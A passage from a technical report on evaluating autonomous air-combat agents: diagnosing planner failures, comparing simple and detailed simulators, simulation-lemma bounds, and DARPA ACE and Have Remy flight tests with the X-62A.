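If the agent still loses with a perfect model, or if the detailed simulator is too slow to plan with, a known winning plan can help narrow down the cause. The tester scores that plan with the agent's internal model. If it scores higher than every plan the agent considered, the agent's search failed to find a plan it would have chosen. If the losing plan scores higher, the agent misjudged the options.

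*Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used this method on robot planners. In a task that involved pushing a T-shaped block, the planner failed 20 times. In 17 of these failures, its model rated the known solution above all 900 recorded candidate plans. In another set of tasks, Metaworld, the model never preferred the known solution. The scoring rule was sound there, because it separated success from failure well on real outcomes, but it did little better than chance on the model's predictions.

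A tester could take a pilot's winning plan and have the Tactical Battle Manager score it using its internal model, the lightweight AFSIM. If the agent scored the plan above its own choice, the plan library would need more templates. If not, the tester could run both plans repeatedly in the full AFSIM and score the outcomes with the agent's own rule. If the losing plan still scored higher, the scoring rule would be faulty. If the winning plan now scored higher, the internal model would be the likely cause.

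A tester who has no winning plan can keep the agent's internal model and try a different search. Yin, Xie and colleagues (2026) did this for three published models on three tasks in *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation*. Their planner simulated the same number of plans but held each action for several steps instead of choosing every step separately. Failures fell from 135 to 61 out of 1,188 episodes. At least 55 per cent of the original failures were therefore avoidable without changing the models (or at least 38 per cent, allowing for chance). A better search might have avoided more.

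The cause of an agent's failures can change after a repair. When Jia and colleagues stored the block-pushing models' numbers at lower precision, misjudged plans replaced the search failures. A tester who improves one part of an agent should repeat the diagnosis before choosing what to improve next.

### Comparing with the best known player

A failure counts against the agent only if someone could have avoided it. *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* (Nishiyama, Ynocente Castro and colleagues, 2020) applies this idea to self-driving cars. After a collision, the method rewinds the simulator by roughly a driver's reaction time, then reruns the last moments with other settings of the same planner or with an agent that specialises in avoiding collisions. If either escapes, the failure was avoidable. Otherwise the scenario is only a candidate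 for the unwinnable category, because a better driver might still have escaped.

The substitute must see what the agent saw and have the same time to decide, or differences in information or time could also explain the result. If chance affects the outcome, one win by the substitute doesn't show that the agent's design caused the failure, because the substitute may have been luckier.

A long-range missile fight may be lost several minutes before anyone dies, so rewinding by a second or two, which suits a car crash, may not go back far enough. To find when the fight was lost, a tester can train a program to predict the winner from the state of the fight. Li and Castor (2026) tried this on simulated two-against-two fights between autonomous agents in *ML Prediction Models to Identify Novel Beyond Visual Range Tactics*, a report from MIT Lincoln Laboratory. The agents come from a programme that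 is developing AI tactics for groups of aircraft fighting beyond visual range, according to DARPA's *AIR* page.

Li and Castor trained four kinds of model on 53 features, including distance between aircraft, altitude, speed and missiles available. The best early predictor, a neural network with a memory, identified the winner with 87.8 per cent accuracy after one minute. The best model overall, which combines many decision trees, reached 91.7 per cent. Both figures are for predicting the winner, though the study also looked at predicting tactical errors.

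A feature that predicts a loss may not explain it. If aircraft with few missiles left usually lose, they may have wasted their missiles, or they may have fired them as a last resort after an earlier mistake. The accuracy of the predictions also needs to be compared with a baseline. Predicting a win for the Tactical Battle Manager in every run against the script would have been right 82.5 per cent of the time, without using any features.

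Such a program is more useful for choosing where to rewind. If an agent's predicted chance of winning drops from 70 to 30 per cent in the fourth minute, the tester can restart the fight just before the drop and try the other reruns from there. If the program can predict the winner after one minute, the starting positions may have decided the fight, which the tester can check by swapping the two sides.

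### A worked example

In an invented example, a planning agent uses a simple simulator as its internal model. It wins 92 per cent of its fights in that simulator and 60 per cent in a detailed one. When it plans with a copy of the detailed simulator instead, it wins 82 per cent of its fights in the detailed simulator.

| Comparison | Gap | Likely causes |
|---|---|---|
| Simple simulator, compared with winning every fight | 8 points | Faulty reasoning, too small a search, unwinnable starts |
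| Detailed simulator, original and perfect internal models | 22 points | Mostly the wrong internal model |
| Perfect internal models in both simulators | 10 points | Hidden information, chance, harder fights |

Some of the 22-point difference may come from extra computing time rather than the internal model. A detailed simulator is usually too slow to plan with during a fight, so the tester had to stop the clock to obtain the 82 per cent, while the 60 per cent came from runs with the clock going. If the original agent wins 65 per cent with the clock stopped, computing time accounts for 5 of the 22 points and the internal model for only 17.

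The tester next reveals the enemy's position, with the clock still stopped:

| | Enemy hidden | Enemy revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Original internal model | 65% | 67% |
| Perfect internal model | 82% | 90% |

If the tester reveals the enemy first, information appears to be worth 2 points and the model 23. If the tester replaces the model first, the model appears to be worth 17 points and information 8. Both calculations are correct. Knowing where the enemy is helps little while the agent misjudges how far its missile can fly, so part of the gain appears only after both changes. Averaging the two orders gives 20 points for the model and 5 for information, but it hides this dependence, and a report should print all four results. (The 17-point gap needs only about 100 runs per version to detect reliably, but the 2-point gap needs about 8,800.)

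Alrasheed and colleagues' results show this dependence. With targets 20 steps away, perfect predictions raised success by only one point because the planner could not benefit from a better model without a longer search or a closer target. A tester might have mistaken that small gain for evidence that the learned model was good enough.

Finally, suppose the best known player wins 88 per cent of the fights in the detailed simulator with the enemy hidden and the clock stopped. The agent with a perfect model won 82 per cent, so better decisions could add at least 6 points. The remaining 12 points may come from unwinnable starts, bad luck and mistakes that both players make.

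### When a wrong internal model is a design fault

The 17 points in the example are due to model mismatch, but the designers are still responsible for them, because they chose the internal model and the aircraft will use it in combat. The Tactical Battle Manager's developers accepted simple motion, full observability and one update a second in return for speed. If the aircraft loses fights because of those simplifications, that is as much a design fault as a bad rule for choosing targets would be.

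The designers are less to blame if they lacked the facts. Nobody can accurately model a secret enemy missile, and a larger engineering budget would not necessarily help. Even so, a good design allows for errors in its model. In the Metaworld tasks, where the planner's model was unreliable, Jia and colleagues gave the planner sections of earlier demonstrations to choose from. When the planner used its model to choose, it solved at most 87 of 168 new tasks. When the researchers ignored the model and averaged the 30 most relevant demonstrations, the robot solved 127. Even with an unreliable model, the designers could change whether the robot relied on it.

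A test report can avoid the argument over blame by stating how often the complete agent fails and how many of those failures disappear with a perfect internal model. Buyers mainly need the first figure, but designers need both because the second shows how much they could gain by improving the model without changing the decision rules.

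## Moving agents and plans from a simple simulator to a detailed one

Three kinds of results from a simple simulator may still hold in a detailed one: an agent's score, the ranking of several agents or plans, and the diagnosed cause of a failure. Any one of these can hold without the others.

A simple simulator can rank two agents correctly even when its win rates are far from those in a detailed simulator. Suppose agent A wins 80 per cent of its fights and agent B wins 70 per cent in the simple simulator, but they win 55 and 45 per cent in the detailed one. Both win rates are off by 25 points, but a tester would still pick the better agent. The ranking can also be wrong when the win rates are close. If A wins 61 per cent and B wins 60 per cent in the simple simulator, but 60 and 61 per cent in the detailed one, the tester would pick the wrong agent even though each win rate is off by only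 one point.

### Comparing scores and rankings

Some of the clearest measurements of how well simulated results match real ones come from robotics, where researchers can run the same policies in simulation and on a real robot. *DREAM* (2026) compares three kinds of policy on two tasks, putting a block into a bowl and packing fruit. Simulated success rates were 7 to 14 percentage points below real ones in every case but one. An error that lowers most scores by similar amounts seldom changes their order, and the simulator ranked the three policies correctly on both tasks.

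In *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026), the simulator ranked two policies correctly in eight of nine combinations of scene and task. In the ninth, the first policy succeeded 40 per cent of the time on the real robot and 37.5 per cent in simulation, while the second succeeded 35 per cent of the time on the robot and 73.75 per cent in simulation. The simulator was close for the first policy but overestimated the second enough to reverse the ranking, so a simulator that is accurate for one agent may be badly wrong for another.

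Testers need separate measures for scores and rankings. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) uses three. Pearson correlation measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line. It can be perfect even if the simulator takes 10 points off every agent, which is why *DREAM* could report correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 despite its pessimistic scores. Spearman correlation looks only at the order. Mean maximum rank violation also takes account of how much a wrong order matters:

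MMRV = average over i of [max over j of |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| × Vᵢⱼ],

where Rᵢ is the real score of policy i, and Vᵢⱼ is 1 if the simulator puts policies i and j in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. For the reversed pair in *YUBI-Real2Sim*, it is 5 points, the real success that a buyer would lose by trusting the simulator. To compare two combat simulators, a tester can use the detailed simulator's win rates in place of the real scores.

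### Comparing causes of failure

An agent might lose 20 per cent of its fights in both simulators, but run out of missiles in one and fly into the ground in the other. A designer who fixed only the first fault would still have an aircraft that hits the ground. Testers can find such differences by comparing individual scenarios as well as overall scores. *SimFusion* (2026), which divides driving tests between a fast simulator and a detailed one, requires the two simulators to agree consistently on individual scenarios before they are combined. Simulators may not agree this closely. Sorokin and colleagues found that fewer than half the failures from one driving simulator recurred in the others.

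A failure found in a low-fidelity simulator can help a tester find one in a high-fidelity simulator, even if it does not recur there exactly. *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (2021) describes a search that first looks for failures of a driving system in a low-fidelity simulator, then uses each one as a demonstration for a learning algorithm in the high-fidelity simulator. The algorithm starts near the end of the demonstration, just before the failure, and gradually moves its starting point back. As it does so, it can adjust the events to suit the new simulator or reject the failure as spurious. In a range of case studies, this method found failures faster than searching the high-fidelity simulator directly.

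An agent may still fail in the two simulators for different reasons, so the tester should also try the same repair in both. Suppose an agent loses in the simple simulator because its plan library contains no flanking attacks. If adding them also prevents the losses in the detailed simulator, the same diagnosis holds there. If the agent flanks and still loses, the losses there have another cause, perhaps a radar limit that the simple simulator leaves out.

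### A bound on how far a score can move

For a fixed policy, a standard result called the simulation lemma limits the difference between its scores in two simulators. The score here is a discounted sum of rewards: a reward t steps in the future counts gᵗ times as much as an immediate one, where the discount factor g is a little below 1. The lemma makes three assumptions:

- rewards lie between 0 and R;
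- for the same state and action, the two simulators' rewards differ by at most e_r;
- their transition probabilities differ by at most e_p in total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event at the next step.

The two scores then differ by at most

e_r/(1 − g) + g × e_p × R/(1 − g)².

The first term adds up the error in the rewards over all future steps. The second covers the risk that the simulators send the agent to different states. This can happen with probability e_p at each step, and the agent can then lose all the reward it would have earned afterwards, which is at most R/(1 − g). The second term has 1 − g squared because this risk is also added up over all future steps.

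With g = 0.99 and R = 1, scores run from 0 to 100. If the rewards are identical and e_p is 0.001, the bound allows a difference of about 10. If e_p is instead 0.01, it allows a difference of 99, which is nearly the full range, so we can learn almost nothing from the bound.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, traced part of the problem to double counting. The usual proof lets the simulators diverge afresh at every step, even after they have already diverged completely. Lobel and Parr instead tracked how much of the two probability distributions still overlaps, which is at least (1 − e_p)ᵗ after t steps. In the notation used here, their bound is

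R/(1 − g) − (R − e_r)/(1 − g(1 − e_p)).

(Their own transition error is twice e_p, because they add up the differences in both directions.)

| Transition error e_p | Standard bound | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 50 |

Lobel and Parr constructed a pair of models that differ by exactly this much, so no formula based only on these quantities can do better. In a military version of their example, an aircraft on patrol earns 1 point per step for as long as it survives. Nothing threatens it in the simple simulator, so it scores 100. The detailed simulator includes a hidden missile site that has a 1 per cent chance of destroying it at each step, and its score falls to about 50.

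The same overlap argument applies to fights that end in a win or a loss. Over T steps, the win rates can differ by at most 1 − (1 − e_p)ᵀ. In a ten-minute fight with one decision per second, a transition error e_p of 0.001 allows a difference of up to 45 percentage points. To guarantee agreement within 5 points, the error must be below about 1 in 12,000 at every step. If the simulators' sensors also differ, e_p has to cover the agent's next observation as well as the next state.

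The problem is even worse with two deterministic simulators. If one flight model puts the aircraft a metre to the left of where the other puts it, the two have no next state in common, so e_p is 1 and the bound is useless. A gap of a hundred kilometres would give the same value, because total variation ignores distance. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) suggests that measures that account for how far apart the predicted states are, such as the Wasserstein distance, are often preferable for continuous motion.

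### Why the real difference is often smaller

The bound assumes the worst error in every state, but a policy reaches only some states. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) proves a version that uses the average error over the states and actions the policy reaches in the simulator. Suppose e_p is 0.01 during slow, close manoeuvring and zero elsewhere, and a long-range agent spends one step in fifty doing so (with each step weighted by its discount). The average error is then 0.0002, and this version allows a difference of about 4 points instead of 99.

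Many errors also have no effect on the score. In an example from Dann and colleagues, a room contains a television showing static. A simulator that leaves out the static predicts the scene badly but can still give every policy exactly the right score. The shape of distant clouds might matter as little in a missile fight. Errors can also cancel, and an agent that keeps observing and correcting its course may recover from a small one. The bound, however, assumes that every divergence changes the score as much as possible.

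These reasons apply best to a policy that had no chance to exploit the simulator. Dann and colleagues point out that a model can be 99 per cent accurate on average and still fail on one crucial transition, which a learning agent can discover and visit repeatedly. The average error over an ordinary pilot's flights would then be little help in judging the agent's score.

In the detailed simulator, a policy trained in the simple one can also score below the best policy by up to twice the bound. The simple simulator may overrate the trained policy and underrate the best one, each by up to the bound. Likewise, if neither agent's score can change by more than 10 points between simulators, an agent that leads by more than 20 in the simple one will also lead in the detailed one. Smaller leads often hold too, because the same errors may affect both agents.

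A simple simulator can match a detailed one's best achievable score and still reward the wrong tactics. The best agent might win 80 per cent of its fights in both, but by flanking in one and attacking head-on in the other. Dann and colleagues therefore propose training a simulator against an opponent that searches for the policy whose score the simulator predicts least accurately. In their experiments on continuous control tasks, this reduced prediction error in strategically important regions by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2.

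Testers could use the same idea without building a new simulator by training an agent whose only reward is disagreement between the simple and detailed simulators. If the agent always heads for low speed and high angles of attack, they would know not to carry over results from those flight conditions.

### One small game in three simulators

*Scalable Semantic Non-Markovian Simulation Proxy for Reinforcement Learning* (Mukherji, Parkar and colleagues, 2023), a study from Arizona State University, trained agents in a fast simulator made of logical rules, then tested them in StarCraft II and AFSIM. It appears to provide strong evidence of transfer to AFSIM.

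The rules run on the group's PyReason software. Under one rule, an agent in a certain cell that chooses to move down does so if the cell below is unblocked. Each statement has a range of truth values, where [1, 1] means true, [0, 0] means false and [0, 1] means unknown. Each rule has a delay, which may be zero, before it takes effect. The program applies every rule whose conditions hold and records which rules it used and when, so a user can trace any outcome to its causes.

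The game used an eight-by-eight grid with the two teams' bases at opposite corners and a few impassable mountains. The first team to reach the other's base won. The learning agent received the exact positions of both players. Its opponent moved closer to the agent's base with probability 0.7 and otherwise acted at random. The agent earned 250 points for winning and lost 250 for losing, 2 for each valid move, and 200 for trying to leave the map or enter a mountain.

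Mukherji and colleagues saved policies at three stages of training and played each one 500 times in each simulator. They did this with one agent on each side and then with five.

| Agents per side | Training epochs | Wins in PyReason | Wins in StarCraft II | Wins in AFSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400,000 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 544,000 | 43.0% | 42.8% | 44.0% |
| 1 | 760,000 | 97.6% | 100% | 100% |
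| 5 | 112,000 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 352,000 | 1.6% | 1.8% | 0% |
| 5 | 1,536,000 | 79.4% | 78.8% | 79.0% |

Average rewards in the other two simulators were within about 8 per cent of those in PyReason. Early and late policies also ranked in the same order in all three, though the gaps between them were so wide that this was an easy test.

The researchers rebuilt the same small game in all three simulators. In AFSIM, the agents still moved from cell to cell and still knew where the enemy was, so the results do not test AFSIM's detailed flight physics, radar or missiles. The states, actions, transitions and observations were all meant to be the same, so a correct copy of the game should produce closely matching results. Mukherji and colleagues themselves call their result portability and reserve "transfer" for a task that is related but different.

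Portability is still worth checking, because a mistake in the connection between an agent and AFSIM could ruin any later experiment. The copies may also have differed slightly. The best single agent failed to win 12 of its 500 games in PyReason but won all 1,000 in the other two. The researchers attribute such differences to randomness in the learned policies. But if the agent had been equally likely to fail in all three, all 12 failures would have occurred in PyReason only about twice in a million such experiments.

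PyReason ran up to nearly 1,000 times faster than StarCraft II. It was about as fast as AFSIM when each agent took few actions, but gained a similarly large lead as the number of actions grew. The tests used 5 and 20 agents per side, choosing actions at random. Some of AFSIM's running time probably goes to features that a grid game does not need. A logic program representing radar and missile guidance would need many more rules, so PyReason's speed advantage could then be much smaller.

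The team also built a version with shooting, where each agent had three bullets, but compared the simulators using only the version without it. In the shooting version, the rule traces helped the team find that the agent had learned to hide behind mountains because it lost 400 points when shot. Halving the penalty produced a more balanced policy. This kind of diagnosis might well carry over to a detailed simulator, since the fault lay in the reward.

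In another experiment in PyReason, each team had one fast agent and one slow one, whose moves took two time steps. The agents' current positions did not show whether a slow agent was halfway through a move. Policies given only the current step won at most 59 per cent of games, while policies also given the previous step reached 85 per cent. The researchers call the game's dynamics non-Markovian, meaning that what happens next depends on more than the current state. Another way to handle this would be to include the unfinished move in the state.

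The group's 2025 follow-up, *Lattice Annotated Temporal (LAT) Logic for Non-Markovian Reasoning*, gives the method a fuller mathematical basis. It also lets the program create locations as agents reach them, so the designer need not list every place in advance. In the paper's tests, this cut memory use by a factor of up to 100,000. One example has a patrol car that moves twice as fast as a patrol on foot. For training agents, the paper again reports simulation up to 1,000 times faster and the same 26-point gain from remembering earlier steps. Faster and more flexible rules reduce the computation needed to train on richer games, but speed and flexibility alone do not make the rules match AFSIM's physics.

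### Ranking plans with a language model, experts and a simulator

Military planners may also want to carry over a ranking made without any simulator. *IFPV* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used language models to write plans for bombers and fighters attacking a defended command centre. It compared three rankings of seven plans: one from a language model that scored each plan without simulating it, one from human experts and one from simulation.

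| Plan | Language model's rank | Experts' rank | Simulation rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The language model ordered four of the 21 possible pairs of plans differently from the simulation, while the experts ordered only one differently. The language model ranked Plan 2 fourth because it looked reasonable, but in simulation its aircraft flew into the opponent's fire and suffered severe losses. The model underrated Plan 5, which avoided fire well and made good use of its escorts. However, the language model ranked the same plan first as the simulation did, and the experts did not.

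Huang and colleagues conclude that reading a plan cannot replace simulating it. But their comparison treats the simulator's results as correct, and where those results differ from the experts' judgments, the experts may be right. The simulator, ACTS, is two-dimensional and runs for at most 20 simulated seconds. A weapon's chance of hitting falls linearly with distance, up to a maximum range. The attackers follow their plan to the end whatever happens, which is suitable for testing the plan but not for predicting what a pilot would do.

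The order of the top two plans may also depend on how much planners value speed and concealment. Plan 6 ranked first in the simulation for its fast approach and overall efficiency, while Plan 1, the experts' favourite, was well concealed and drew little fire. The overall score is the success rate minus penalties for losses, ammunition use and departures from the planned route. Weighting those penalties differently could change the ranking even with the same physics.

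Another experiment in the paper shows how much a plan's success rate may depend on the simulated opponent. Seven plans faced three versions of the opponent: one without a model for predicting the attackers' movements, one with a model trained in the standard way, and one with a model whose training gave extra weight to bombers. Of the seven, Plan 3 succeeded most often against the first version (84 per cent) and least often against the second (50 per cent). Plan 1 succeeded least often against the first (62 per cent) and most often against the second (90 per cent). Against the third, both succeeded 53.3 per cent of the time.

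Some of this reordering may be due to chance. The success rates against the second opponent are all multiples of 10 per cent, which is consistent with 10 runs, and those against the third are consistent with 15. If the samples were that small, even the difference between 90 and 50 per cent could easily arise by chance. Testing whether the ranking carries over would require running the plans many more times and then trying them in a simulator with altitude, realistic sensors and an independently designed opponent.

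### From one enemy to two

Researchers also use "transfer" for moving an agent to a new task inside the same simulator. In *Transfer Learning of Air Combat Behavior*, Toubman, Roessingh and colleagues (2016), working at the Netherlands Aerospace Centre, trained a pair of simulated F-16s against one enemy and then gave the pair two enemies. The study shows that experience can help and hinder an agent at once. It cannot show how well an agent copes with more detailed physics, because the aircraft, radar and missiles stayed the same.

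The agents learned by dynamic scripting, which builds a policy from rules written by experts. One rule fires a missile if an enemy is on radar within 80 kilometres and the aircraft has missiles left. Each rule has a weight that sets its chance of being selected. After a fight, the algorithm raises or lowers the weights of the rules the agent used, depending on how likely the agent's missiles were to hit. An agent moved to a new task keeps its weights.

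In training, the single enemy switched between three tactics. The two enemies used either one of those tactics or a new one, called lead-trail, in which the first aircraft turns away to draw the attackers towards the second. For each tactic, the researchers ran 150 sequences with experienced agents and 150 with beginners, and each sequence had 150 fights.

| Enemy tactic | Wins in first fight, beginners and experienced | Wins in last 30 fights, beginners and experienced | Total wins, beginners and experienced |
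|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 43.3%, 79.3% | 73.5%, 80.8% | 15,697, 18,092 |
| Evading | 33.3%, 49.3% | 56.3%, 61.8% | 11,220, 13,025 |
| Close range | 54.7%, 77.3% | 69.0%, 74.9% | 14,970, 16,597 |
| Lead-trail | 20.0%, 36.7% | 53.1%, 58.1% | 11,338, 10,348 |

Against the new tactic, experienced agents did better than beginners at the start and at the end but won about 9 per cent fewer fights overall. They needed 86 fights to reach their final level, compared with 64 for beginners. Toubman and colleagues suspect that the old rules worked just well enough to delay the search for better ones. A tester who measured only the first fight, or only the last 30, would have missed the lower overall win rate.

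The gains against familiar tactics may be partly due to an easier task. The experienced agents won 79.3 per cent of their first fights against two enemies using the default tactic, but only 64.4 per cent of their last fights against the single enemy with mixed tactics. The researchers suggest that the second enemy may simply have been another easy target. The comparison also leaves out the roughly 100 fights the agents needed to learn the first task. That training is worthwhile only if designers can reuse the experience often enough.

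In later work, *Calculated Moves*, Toubman (2020) trained groups of four aircraft in automated simulations and then had F-16 pilots fight them in a simulator. In preliminary tests, aircraft controlled by learned scripts sometimes wavered between attacking one enemy and defending against another. Toubman notes that this may have been quite effective in automated fights, but it looked too unlike human behaviour for pilot training. He therefore changed the algorithm to produce finite-state machines, in which an aircraft follows one clearly defined behaviour at a time.

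Sixteen active pilots and one former pilot took part, and five weapons instructors rated recordings of the fights. On six of nine questions, the instructors rated the learned behaviour as equivalent to behaviour written by professionals. On two others, the learned aircraft scored higher, for coming within threatening range and for reacting to the pilots' weapons more often. The last comparison was inconclusive. These ratings measure whether the aircraft made suitable training opponents, so an agent could transfer well by that standard and still lose more fights against people than against scripts.

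### Training first in a simple simulator

A policy trained in a simple simulator can be a starting point for further training in the detailed one, so it does not have to work there unchanged. In *Mixed-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning for Aircraft Conflict-Resolution* (2025), Moec, Groot and Ellerbroek tried this at Delft University of Technology with software that keeps civil aircraft apart. They trained each of five learning algorithms for 3 million time steps and varied how many of those steps took place in the simple simulator.

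When an algorithm called SAC did the first 60 per cent of its training steps in the simple simulator and the rest in the detailed one, it scored 24 per cent more reward in the detailed simulator than when it trained only there, and training took 20 per cent less time. Another algorithm, DDPG, did 40 per cent of its steps in the simple simulator, scored 37 per cent more reward and trained in 16 per cent less time. But starting in the simple simulator made almost no difference, or made the result worse, for A2C and PPO, the two algorithms that learn only from their most recent experience.

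SAC and DDPG store past experience in a replay buffer and learn from it repeatedly. Moec and colleagues suggest that this may make the change of simulator less abrupt. PPO and A2C discard old experience, so after the move they learn only from the new simulator, starting with a policy that may suit it badly. The explanation is plausible but needs a direct test, such as emptying the buffer when the agent moves. If SAC and DDPG then lost their advantage, the stored experience was probably the reason for it. Liu and colleagues' multi-fidelity policy gradients avoid a sudden change by using both simulators at every update.

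The best split between simple and detailed simulation for keeping civil aircraft apart may not suit combat. To look for one that does, a tester can train several agents with different shares of simple simulation and score them all in the detailed simulator. Another agent should train only in the detailed simulator, for the same total computing time rather than the same number of steps, because simple steps take less time to compute. Each option needs several random seeds, and the tester should rerun the best split with new seeds.

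Sometimes only the training method carries over, and even that may need changes. *ACE* (Greco, 2026) reports difficulties in moving the training of dogfighting agents from toy models to JSBSim. With carefully designed rewards, agents learned reliably in the toy models. In JSBSim, results depended more on the starting conditions and on details of the reward, and the aircraft more often oscillated or used poor tactics. Several things became harder at once, including the flight physics, the variety of scenarios, the hidden information and the opponent. To learn which one caused the trouble, a designer would have to add them one at a time and retrain after each.

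## Checking simulation results in flight

A flight test uses a real aircraft, so nobody has to model how it moves, and part of P, in the notation used earlier, is real. Other parts of the fight may still be simulated. If testers fly the jet against an opponent that exists only in a computer, the rest of P is simulated. If they fly it against a real opponent but give the agent the opponent's exact position instead of making the agent find it, O is simulated.

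Most of the publicly known American test flights have used the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School operates at Edwards Air Force Base in California. Its control system can imitate the handling of other aircraft. In The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*, Lockheed Martin engineer Que Harris explains that agents send commands to the jet as if to a simulated model of it. An agent can therefore move from the simulator to the jet with its inputs and outputs unchanged. This also makes it easy to give the agent data about simulated enemies in flight.

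### Air Combat Evolution

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme (ACE), which began with the AlphaDogfight Trials, first put agents in control of the X-62A in December 2022. According to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), the software came from EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. Shield AI had bought Heron Systems, the winner of the trials, in 2021. The programme skipped a planned phase of flights with small-scale aircraft, which saved a year or more.

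ACE shared the 12 flights that month with a programme run by the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL). ACE's agents dogfought computer-generated opponents, while AFRL's agents fought a simulated enemy beyond visual range. The weapons were also simulated. Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE, said the team had no major problems but "did encounter some differences compared to simulation-based results". DARPA did not describe the differences.

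Hefron told reporters that the agents had consistently beaten human pilots in simulation, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that those simulations had no rules against overloading the airframe. Engineers added the rules before the live flights. The agents may therefore have been less capable in a real jet than their earlier wins suggest.

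In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a crewed F-16. The team started with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to offensive ones and finished with nose-to-nose passes. Kohler (2024) writes in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were just over a second apart. Air & Space Forces Magazine gives the speed as Mach 2, but Kohler works for the test wing that flew the aircraft. Hatch and Kozaitis report in *AF Secretary Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards* that Frank Kendall, then Air Force secretary, rode in the X-62A's front seat on 2 May 2024.

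Nobody outside the programme can compare the agents' win rates in these fights and in simulation. Officials withheld the results for "national security reasons", according to Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024). Hefron did say that gaps remained between simulated and real tests. Brandon Tseng, a co-founder of Shield AI, told The War Zone that its fighter agent wins 99.9 per cent of engagements, but the published remark does not specify the opponents, the starting positions, the number of fights or whether they were simulated.

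The published evidence is mostly about safety. The X-62A made 21 flights for ACE between December 2022 and September 2023, and the safety pilots on board never had to take control from an agent. That is encouraging, but the sample is small. If the flights are treated as independent trials, the 95 per cent interval for the takeover rate extends to 16 per cent. The agents also changed between flights, as the team reprogrammed them almost daily and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software.

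### The gun approach

Changing the software often helps development but makes it harder to collect good statistics. James Valpiani, the school's commandant at the time, said engineers could upload new software while the jet waited to take off and switch between versions of an agent in the air. Switching in flight lets a tester compare two versions in the same aircraft and weather, much as giving two agents the same random seeds does in simulation. Because the aircraft gets lighter as it burns fuel, it would be wise to alternate which version goes first.

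The most specific public account of a change comes from a developer, Shield AI. Its *Autonomy for the World* says that its agents had to pass tests in a detailed simulator and then on real aircraft hardware on the ground before they flew. They were expected to kill the opponent in more than 90 per cent of the fights they started with the advantage, and to be killed in fewer than 10 per cent of those they started on the defensive. Shield AI runs millions of simulated dogfights a day, so it can measure these percentages with almost no random error, but whether they hold in the air depends on how realistic the simulator is.

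During early flights, pilots found that the agent was too aggressive when it closed in for a gunshot. They suggested a rule of thumb that limits closing speed based on the distance to the opponent. Engineers added this constraint to the agent's training, and Shield AI reports immediate improvements in precision and safety but gives no figures.

The pilots might have objected because closing quickly leaves little time to aim or react. The safety rules required at least 1,000 feet between the aircraft. Using invented speeds as an example, an agent 3,000 feet behind its opponent and closing at 600 feet per second reaches that limit in 3.3 seconds. At 100 feet per second, the agent has 20 seconds to aim, and the safety pilot has time to react.

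Nothing in Shield AI's account suggests that the simulator modeled the aircraft's flight incorrectly in this case. An agent that is rewarded for killing quickly and penalized only slightly for near-collisions has no reason to slow down. The remedy was to change the training objective, since a better aerodynamic model would not have corrected the behavior.

The safety rules also made the live fight a different contest from the simulated one. The AlphaDogfight rules had rewarded shots from as close as 500 feet, but over Edwards an agent that came within 1,000 feet would have ended the fight. Even if the simulator's physics had been perfect, a win rate from one contest would not have carried over directly to the other.

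### Have Remy and its simulated missiles

ACE had flown first and made adjustments afterwards. In 2025, Have Remy, a project of the Test Pilot School and Lockheed Martin's Skunk Works, set out to test a method for transferring agents from simulation to flight, using missile evasion as the task. Lockheed Martin disclosed the project in February 2026.

Aerospace America describes the process from interviews with participants. Lockheed Martin built dozens of agents and trained them in simplified missile fights with randomly varied conditions. The best agents then moved from lower- to medium- to high-fidelity simulation. At the high-fidelity stage, students from the school sat in a simulator cockpit and watched the manoeuvres they expected to experience in the air. At least five agents went on to about half a dozen live flights that autumn.

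The crew took off by hand, chose an agent and a scenario on a tablet, and pressed "go". The agent flew until it had dodged the missile, been hit or exceeded a safety limit. Then the crew took over again and either landed or set up another run.

The jet, its loads and its responses to the controls were real, but the missile was simulated. Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* (2026) reports that the onboard AI detected the missile, but the warning was also simulated, so there was nothing for a sensor to detect. If the simulated missile turned more slowly than a real one would, the agents could have evaded it both in the simulator and over Edwards, but failed to evade a real missile.

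### How domain randomization works

The random variation in Have Remy's training is called domain randomization. *AI Simulation by Digital Twins* (2025), a survey, calls it the most common approach to moving learned behaviour from simulation to the real world. It works as follows:

1. The designer lists the quantities that the simulator may have wrong, such as the aircraft's weight, its drag, the delay before it responds to a command or the missile's speed.
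2. The designer gives each one a range that should include the true value.
3. At the start of each training run, the program draws a value for each quantity from its range. The agent usually does not learn what the values are.
4. The agent fights the run and receives its score.
5. The learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise its average score over many such draws.

As before, J(θ, ξ) is the expected score of policy θ when the physical parameters are ξ. Ordinary training optimizes θ for the highest J at a single ξ, while domain randomization optimizes it for the highest average J over all ξ in the ranges.

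In an invented example, the designer does not know whether the real jet responds to a command after a short or long delay. An agent can turn early, or it can turn at the last moment, which works very well if the delay is short.

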